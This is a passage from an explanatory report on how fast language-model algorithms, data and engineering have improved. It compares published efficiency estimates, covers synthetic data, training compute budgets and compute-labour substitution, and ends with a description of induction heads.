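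A poorly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer look better than it is. The experiments used single-layer LSTMs because these beat two-layer versions at every size tested, but nobody knows whether that holds for models a thousand times larger. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and very few have done the same for LSTMs. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which would make the Transformer look worse than it is because attention has little chance to benefit from distant text. The experiments cannot establish which of these two effects is larger.

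The study did not compare datasets, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It also counts only operations, which leaves out how fully a model uses the hardware. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to go through them in order, so the Transformer keeps modern chips much busier.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already distinguished methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale. Using training compute figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, they put the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50, below the 77 that Gundlach's team extrapolated for that year. They then tested several methods in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

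Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on a chip, together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, although they were expected to help equally at both sizes. Two forms of attention designed to be more efficient improved with scale, as expected, with gains rising from 0.67 and 0.52 to 0.93 and 0.96. A gain below 1 means that a method wastes compute, so neither saved compute during training, even in the larger model.

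Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and one of the results looks wrong. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.42 against 3.54). Under the definition Sanderson's team uses, its gain should therefore be at least 1, not 0.96. The experiments still support the general idea that a method's value can change with scale, and they suggest that some supposedly constant gains shrink.

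### Why the rate depends on the comparison

Suppose a developer never changes its mixture-of-experts Transformer design but trains a new version each year with 4.1 times as much compute, the historical growth rate for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63% more efficient every year (the published exponents would give slightly more). Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their weights for every token, they are always exactly twice as efficient, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

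Both rates describe the same models, and the example involves no new inventions. The 63% comes entirely from larger budgets, which move the developer further along two curves that were already diverging. The saving over an LSTM is real, but it doesn't help a developer who switched to Transformers years ago predict how much better next year's methods will be. A forecaster who applies a historical rate of algorithmic progress to a world where training budgets have stopped growing would expect gains that only larger budgets can bring.

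Small developers also get less from the same inventions. Gundlach's team estimates that, at 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may amount to a gain of only about twentyfold. By comparison, Moore's law, the trend in which chips double in power every two years, would give a 32-fold gain in a decade.

The zero in the example is correct only if mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that they don't, citing two studies that found the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ too much for either to be very trustworthy, but if the gain does grow with compute, a third major invention depends on scale and the 88% is too low.

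Scale-dependence also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that saves 5% in a small trial is easy to mistake for noise or bad tuning, even if it would save 90% in a large run. The opposite mistake is also common. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Larger experiments reduce both errors. Forethought concludes that more compute makes good algorithms easier to discover, and that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM on today's budgets. If so, new methods are partly a result of having more compute for experiments.

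### Six annual rates

Estimates of how fast methods improve range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest is from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). The highest is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. A guess by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ho's best guess fall in between.

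| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Training compute for a fixed loss, with model size and data held fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pre-training compute compared with an LSTM, as budgets grow, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss, from a statistical fit, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | about 4 | Cost of a given result at a frontier company, including better use of hardware |
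| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 (2 to 50) | All training compute for a given capability, including better data and post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Least training compute that matches a score another model has already reached, 2023–2025 |

The rate of 1.6 comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Contestants train a model of about 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The model size and data are fixed, so larger budgets and better text cannot improve the result. Gundlach found that almost all of the speed-up came from reducing the number of operations. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only 1.1, although the starting code was already well optimised.

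He dates the starting recipe to 2019 because it resembles GPT-2's, so a total gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years works out to about 1.6-fold a year. The contestants achieved that gain in about two years, which would be more than fivefold a year. Starting in 2019 is reasonable because many of the ideas they used are older than the contest, but the estimate depends heavily on that choice. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises his estimate to 2.2-fold a year.

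Gundlach notes that his team's ablation experiments implied a gain of only 2.85 between 2019 and 2023, whereas the rate in the speedrun contest implies 6.8. He thinks his team probably overlooked some inventions, but he also suspects that contestants tuned some tricks to one small model. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale.

Amodei uses a broader measure. He calls an improvement a "compute multiplier" of 2 if it lets a company get the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The measure includes gains from running the model more efficiently on the same chips, and he says new chips have the same effect. His guess of a factor of 4 a year follows a remark that an older estimate of 1.68 left out efficiency and hardware, so the 4 may include both. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3 a year, a figure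 Byrnes takes from Epoch AI, a factor of about 3 remains for everything else. Amodei can see data that outsiders cannot, but he gave no calculation.

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is meant to cover post-training and data as well. He finds it plausible but odd. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain much of the discrepancy, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

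MIRI's figure measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. Aaron Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then calculated the yearly rate of decline. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. In his full post, the rates for individual scores range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is far too noisy to support a precise figure. Overall, he expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

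Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Once one company has built a strong model, others know it is possible, and they can copy published techniques and train small models on its outputs. None of this helps the leading company build something better. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the estimate fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that claim. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks and to use extra compute on reasoning. But he agreed that 3 is too low for catching up, and for one score level he forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year.

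### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models are the largest single change since 2023. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's conventional models at different amounts of training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a conventional model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a conventional model would have needed about nine times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-4o, which they assume was o1's starting point.

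Across several tests and pairs of models, the gains from adopting reasoning ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. This was a one-time gain, so it is not evidence of another tenfold gain the next year. An annual rate that includes it depends on which years the average covers.

About half of the gain came from the reasoning training and half from letting the model write more before it answers. This split was inferred from comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Since gains multiply, each half is a factor of about 3. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which the comparison doesn't account for.

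The estimate relies on few data points and on guesses about which conventional model each reasoning model came from. It also applies best to work with answers that are easy to check. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined, and little improvement in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points, so the benefit was broader than that of many earlier post-training techniques.

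### The argument about double counting

Byrnes begins with three estimates that seem to confirm one another. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months. Amodei's guess implies six months. Another study by Gundlach and colleagues, on the cost of running models, implies about seven and a half. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the three figures measure different things. He divides progress into five categories:

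- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the network's design and the way training adjusts the weights. Apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's allocation, he estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that make long prompts practical, mainly by reducing the memory that attention needs. He thinks these matter a great deal but could not put a number on them.
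- Optimisations for particular chips and training set-ups. These can save several-fold, but they have a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including text that larger models write for smaller ones. He thinks this explains most of the fall in running costs.
- Changes that do not fit on an efficiency scale, such as reasoning, training on human ratings, and handling images.

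On this view, the eight-month figure mostly reflects the growing value of the switch to Transformers. Amodei's figure is harder to explain, because four-fold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes cannot find anything like that in the first category. He suspects much of it comes from counting optimisations twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. They have improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5, but an outsider sees only a larger cluster running at the same 60%. Crediting algorithms with a 1.5-fold gain on top of the full growth in compute would count the engineers' work twice.

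Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

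Readers raised several objections. One collected published figures for chip utilisation in large training runs, which rose from 30% in 2019 to 38–55% in later years. This supports Byrnes's view that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady. The same reader listed about 15 newer techniques that Gundlach's team had not tested. A member of the team replied that many of them came after the period their study covers. Byrnes had originally estimated the gain since the Transformer at a factor of 3 to 5, but raised it to 10 after such comments.

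Ho's statistical fit could easily count some of the benefit of larger compute budgets as algorithmic progress, because compute and publication date rise together in the data and the formula assumes the same scaling exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. In principle, the fit can separate the two effects, since the data include models of different sizes from the same years. If a later Transformer did no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the fit should show no algorithmic progress.

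A third objection is that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction but thought a large acceleration unlikely, since the easiest discoveries should have come first. Ho, however, thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, which Byrnes mostly puts in a separate category.

Byrnes argues persuasively that nobody should multiply these rates together or treat them as confirming one another. His low figure for the core algorithm is less well supported. The speedrun, which holds data and model size fixed and documents every record, shows about a 30-fold gain since the GPT-2 recipe, three times his upper limit. Some of that gain probably would not carry over to a larger model, but nobody has published a test of all the changes together at frontier scale.

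## Data work and engineering by people

The experiments behind most estimates of algorithmic progress held the training text fixed or borrowed a rough figure for its effect. Patel and Han varied the text in a September 2026 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training text collection and one published model recipe (the network's design, training algorithm and settings). They then trained small models on combinations of text and recipe, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

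The oldest recipe was for GPT-2, and the newest was for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered much more carefully from far larger scrapes of the web. Comparing the models by loss would have favoured those trained on text like the test text, so Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

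At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. If the two were independent, changing both would give a gain of about 44. But the gain that Patel and Han measured when they changed both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two gains therefore overlap a great deal, and the size of each depends on which comes first. If both single figures start from the 2019 baseline, the possibilities are:

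| Order | Gain from text | Gain from recipes | Text's share (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text improves first | 12.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Recipes improve first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of the two orders | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Text comes out ahead in either order, but only barely in the second.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the text explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores across the grid of combinations. But roughly additive effects on scores don't imply that the compute savings multiply. If a better recipe adds two points on any text, and scores climb faster with compute on the newer text, a developer using the newer text could gain the same two points with less extra compute, so the recipe's compute-equivalent gain is smaller there. The grid also has only one training run per combination,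 so noise may account for some of the mismatch.

### How far the result extends

The experiment may exaggerate the value of text at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, and every useless page takes up some of it. Patel and Han think a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. They think strict filtering works worse than a bigger, dirtier collection because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. They also tested models too small to benefit from many newer recipes, which developers designed for long prompts or for keeping large runs stable.

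In another respect, the experiment probably understates the value of text. At 20 tokens per weight, a budget of 10^19 FLOP covers training on about six billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is big enough. The gain of 12 therefore comes almost entirely from better text. A frontier developer in 2025 also needed far more text than OpenWebText contains. Training Chinchilla on that dataset alone would have taken more than 150 passes through it.

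The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code, patents and parliamentary debates, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to their benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge found in ordinary English web pages. A coding benchmark could easily have ranked the collections differently. Patel and Han also tuned only the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) carefully, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be wider than their error bars.

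### The case that most progress is data progress

A year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed nearly the same experiment and bet "very substantially" on the datasets. He objected to dividing progress into compute and algorithms, with "algorithms" covering everything compute doesn't explain. In his experience, few true algorithmic changes had made much difference since about 2022. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and training on specially chosen data late in pre-training, and he thought both depended heavily on the data.

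Millidge's best example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He writes that their designs and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 is much better. Llama 2 learned from mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble what benchmarks test. He compares the effect to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam since birth. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

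Such improvements are easy to credit to scale. A model of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's would have shown how much the newer data contributed, but OpenAI never released one and probably never trained one. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and his example has other possible explanations, since Qwen3's dataset was also larger.

Whether he is right depends on how progress is measured. Some readers attributed the factor that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain to data, but a co-author of that study rejected this reading in the discussion of Millidge's essay. The study measures loss on a fixed text, and training on exam questions may do little to help a model predict that text. Another reader made the same point about the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, which is also based on loss. The measured growth in pre-training efficiency could therefore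 come mainly from the Transformer and larger budgets, and most of the rise in benchmark scores since 2022 from data.

Ho doubts that better data can explain all of the measured progress. One reason, he notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

### Data that developers make

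Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training another model or a later version of itself. It raises the same accounting problem as distillation. Epoch AI points out that analysts usually count only the student's training compute, so the teacher's compute shows up as an efficiency gain.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) explicitly uses this convention. Its experiments extend a limited collection of text either by repeating it or by having a model with 1.7 billion weights paraphrase each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. The paper excludes the compute used for paraphrasing from training compute, on the grounds that paraphrasing happens outside the training run.

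How much this omission matters depends on the sizes of the two models. The paraphrasing model uses 3.4 × 10^9 FLOP to write each token, and a student model with 500 million weights uses 3 × 10^9 FLOP to train on it. Leaving out the writing would therefore omit more than half of the total compute. For a student with 70 billion weights, the writing adds less than 1% to the training compute, unless the developer uses a much larger paraphrasing model.

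Synthetic data doesn't always help. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training on synthetic data before training on natural language. When natural text was plentiful, spending compute on this extra phase was no better than spending it on more natural text at any of three budgets between 10^18 and 9 × 10^18 FLOP. None of the synthetic methods improved significantly faster with compute than natural text did, so there was no clear sign that they would catch up in larger runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely synthetic training data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human writing.

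Developers also pay people to produce data. Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from AI companies. These suppliers once relied on crowds of casual workers but increasingly hire doctors, scientists and other specialists, who write questions and record how they reach the answers. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for an effort called Project Mercury.

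Much of the newer spending goes into reinforcement-learning environments. An environment has a task, a simulated place to carry it out and an automatic way to score the result. For example, the model might have to buy a particular item on a copy of a shopping website, or rebuild a piece of real software until its version passes the original's tests.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 96% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is below 0.01%, so the training algorithm almost never has a success to reinforce. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because better pre-training data had raised the success rate. In a study of algorithms, the improvement would be attributed to reinforcement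 learning, although the same algorithm might have failed on an earlier model.

Forethought divides data improvements into quantity, quality and coverage. More coding tasks of the same difficulty add quantity, while better demonstrations of the same skill add quality. Recordings of people building spreadsheets add coverage if earlier data contained only finished spreadsheets. Much of the work on quality has moved training data closer to the best that human experts produce, either by filtering out bad text or by paying for good examples. Going past that level is harder because there are no better examples to buy. Reinforcement learning already exceeds that level in some areas, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

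### What engineers do

A laboratory also needs people who can train a large model without the run failing. Their work includes dividing the model among thousands of chips, writing kernels (the low-level programs that carry out each operation), choosing how many bits represent each number, preventing sudden jumps in the loss, tuning settings and finding faults.

The first task is unavoidable because of memory alone. A common way of training with AdamW takes about 16 bytes for each weight, because the chips store the weight, the latest signal about how to change it and running averages of past signals. For a model with 700 billion weights, that is about 11 terabytes, the memory of 140 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip keeps a full copy of all these numbers, so this model could not be trained that way. ZeRO, a method from 2020, gives each chip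 only part of these numbers and has the chips exchange what they need.

Using fewer bits per number lets a chip calculate faster but makes rounding errors larger. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the H800, a chip Nvidia sold in China, has a peak speed about 1.5 times as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer can use that extra speed only if the training run still converges despite the larger rounding errors.

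Training can be unstable even in tiny models. When Patel and Han trained one on the Pile with a GPT-3-style recipe, the signals that adjust the weights occasionally spiked. They could repeat a small run, but a company in the middle of one very large run has to detect the problem, return to a saved copy of the model and work out what to change.

Larger models are harder to tune for the same reason. Patel and Han searched for the best learning rate at five combinations of model size and amount of data, then fitted a formula to predict it for most of the other runs. Frontier developers also extrapolate from small runs, because nobody can afford to train a flagship model repeatedly to find the best setting.

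### Why engineering hardly shows in efficiency figures

FlashAttention, from 2022, is a good example. Attention compares every token in a passage with every other, producing a table of scores that take up two bytes each. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the table has about four million scores and takes up 8 megabytes. For 131,072 tokens, it has 17 billion scores and takes up 34 gigabytes, and a large model computes many such tables in every layer. Older programs wrote each table to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the chip's arithmetic units were idle much of the time.

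FlashAttention never stores the whole table of attention scores. It loads a small block of tokens into the chip's fastest memory, computes their scores, adds the result to running totals and discards the scores before moving to the next block. Apart from rounding, the output is identical to that of standard attention. The number of operations stays about the same, and can rise slightly because the program recomputes some discarded scores during training.

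The compute-equivalent gain in FLOP is therefore about 1, which means no gain. But training takes less time, and long prompts become practical. Byrnes makes a similar point about changes to attention itself in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Beyond a fairly short prompt, the original Transformer's memory demands would have left the chips doing almost no useful work. A 2019 variant fixed this but made the model worse, and later variants recovered most of the lost performance. The later variants might look like no progress when compared with the original on short prompts.

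A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the running time, each chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak speed it actually achieves. Good engineering raises utilisation and makes it possible to use more chips and run them for longer. These improvements increase the total FLOP, so analysts who see only that figure attribute them to compute. Patel and Han think this increase was the main value of recent work on models. If so, the gain of 3.7 measures a side benefit of that work.

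GPT-4.5 shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI has not published details of the training run, but Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rental price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days, near the middle of these ranges, takes 173 million chip-hours and costs about $350 million at $2 an hour. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, it would perform 6 × 10^26 operations, but no large run comes close to full speed. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which have the same peak speed but slower connections. Raising this run's utilisation from 20% to 35% would add 9 × 10^25 operations with the same chips, about 150 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

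Chip failures also become routine at this size. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a machine with eight chips runs for more than seven months between failures, while a cluster of 60,000 has one every 44 minutes. Each failure stops the whole run unless engineers have found a way to continue without the broken chip, and a lost day costs about $2.9 million.

The reconstruction also shows that the estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 that Mertens and colleagues used is almost certainly too high. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at 100% utilisation would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 operations with 16-bit numbers, and at most twice that with 8-bit numbers.

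### Final runs and everything before them

Most of the compute that developers spend on research never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with all research and development compute at three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
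| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their filings before going public, but OpenAI's is less certain. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute bought in 2024 worth $2 billion. If it had assumed three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. The investor documents also dated from September and included a forecast for the rest of the year.

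The other 90% includes synthetic data and models that OpenAI trained but never released, as well as experiments. Spending also differs from operations performed, because chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers look for bugs. If final runs achieved 30% utilisation and everything else 10%, OpenAI's final runs would account for 24% of the operations instead of 9.6%, which is still a minority.

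Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked elsewhere, but three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. However, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain.

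OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to documents described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the 2025 total. The remaining $8.6 billion had to cover staff, data and other suppliers, so researchers cost less than that, but these figures don't show how much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

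Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and running Claude inside the company. Claude now does some of the staff's work, which makes spending on compute harder to separate from spending on labour.

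### Can more researchers replace more compute?

If experiments use most of the compute, hiring more researchers may achieve little unless they also get more chips. Economists describe this kind of relationship with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

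F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits F. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Take a laboratory with equal weights on the two inputs, and set K, L and F to 1. Keeping compute fixed while adding staff multiplies its research effort as follows:

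| σ | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows are close for a doubling. They diverge only when labour grows much faster than compute, so past hiring may be little help in predicting what a huge increase in labour would do. Tadepalli uses the value of 0.61 in a formula of the same kind.

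Progress may also increase by less than research effort does. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to F^λ, where λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, the 47% gain in research effort in the first row raises the rate of improvement by 21%.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changes in the prices of labour and compute between 2014 and 2024. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. Their 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

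Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that informative experiments must grow along with frontier models. In that case, a company whose experiment compute and model size both grow fivefold can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. When they replaced K with the ratio of experiment compute to training compute, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

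The answer depends on what counts as the input. Random error does not explain the conflict, because even with the larger of the two reported standard errors, the first estimate is clearly above 1 and the second is probably below it.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's experiment compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. The regression then uses training compute to help explain compute per employee, which is itself calculated from training compute. A close fit is therefore unsurprising, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate avoids this circularity, but it may not distinguish a need for bigger experiments from a willingness to replace people with chips.

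### What inventions have cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) also studies the need for compute, by looking at how much particular inventions used. It lists 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute behind the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, a tiny fraction of the compute that later trained Chinchilla.

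Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most such methods do the same mathematics more efficiently, so engineers can test them without training a model to the end. They may still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, required a cluster about as powerful as 50 H100s. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s, could have developed about half of the innovations.

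Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so published experiments have shrunk relative to the models that use their results. This counts against the assumption that experiments must grow as fast as frontier training compute to be useful.

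But Barnett could count only reported experiments. The count omits failed ideas, most of the later tests of whether an idea still worked in a larger model, and innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret. The reported compute can also exceed what an invention needed. The FlashAttention paper's experiments took 6 × 10^20 FLOP, 15 times as much as the Transformer paper's, although FlashAttention's mathematics guaranteed the same output as ordinary attention.

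Barnett's low figures are compatible with the small share of compute that OpenAI used for final runs. Finding a good idea can take little compute, but a company preparing to spend $350 million on one run has to decide which of hundreds of ideas to include, and many that look good in small models fail in large ones. Researchers with better judgement can run fewer tests, but they can't yet do without them. This suggests that labour replaces compute fairly easily in inventing methods but much less easily in checking them at scale.

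### Why the drivers can't be fully separated

The contributions of compute, algorithms and human work on data and systems are hard to separate because one can be converted into another. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 10^25 on having an older model write part of the training text, and the new text improves the result as much as tripling the pre-training compute would have. If analysts leave out the compute used to write the text, they credit data with the whole gain. If they include it, compute rose 1.2-fold and gets 17% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If researchers had invented a new way to filter the synthetic text, analysts could reasonably credit the rest to algorithms, though the engineers who made the older model run efficiently enough could reasonably get some credit too.

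Outsiders often can't tell which of these things a company did. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 language models against 24 indicators of openness about pre-training. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between a model and its successor, and rose in only six. The persistent gaps included what the training text consisted of and how much compute the developer used.

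A company could learn more by training a model on every combination of old and new compute budgets, methods and data. That would take eight runs, four of them at the full new budget. At GPT-4.5's scale those four would cost about $1.4 billion, and the company would expect in advance that at least three of them would produce models worse than its best. Even then, each driver's share of the gain would depend on the order in which the company counted the drivers.

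## Model designs improved by studying what networks do inside

Developers can get nearly all the gains described so far without knowing what a trained network has learned. Model design is a good place to look for gains that do depend on this knowledge, because researchers can train models with and without a design change and compare the results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits several designs to interpretability. The best-known case began with a simple copying mechanism.

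### How two attention heads copy a pattern

An attention layer has many heads working in parallel. For every token, each head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. The query and keys determine which tokens the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies.

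Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, with each word being one token. Two heads in different layers can then predict "Lovelace":

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Lovelace", it adds to the activations the information that the previous token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches any token preceded by "Ada", so it attends to "Lovelace".
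3. That later head copies "Lovelace" forward, which raises the word's probability of coming next.

Researchers call the later head an induction head. After the sequence A B … A, it predicts B, even if A and B never appeared together in the training data.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt without any change to its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the output of every induction head to zero in three models. On made-up token sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

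Induction heads are among the best-understood mechanisms in language models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a simplified Transformer on a minimal task moves its weights through only 19 dimensions. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for why the induction head appeared.

### H3 and the copying test

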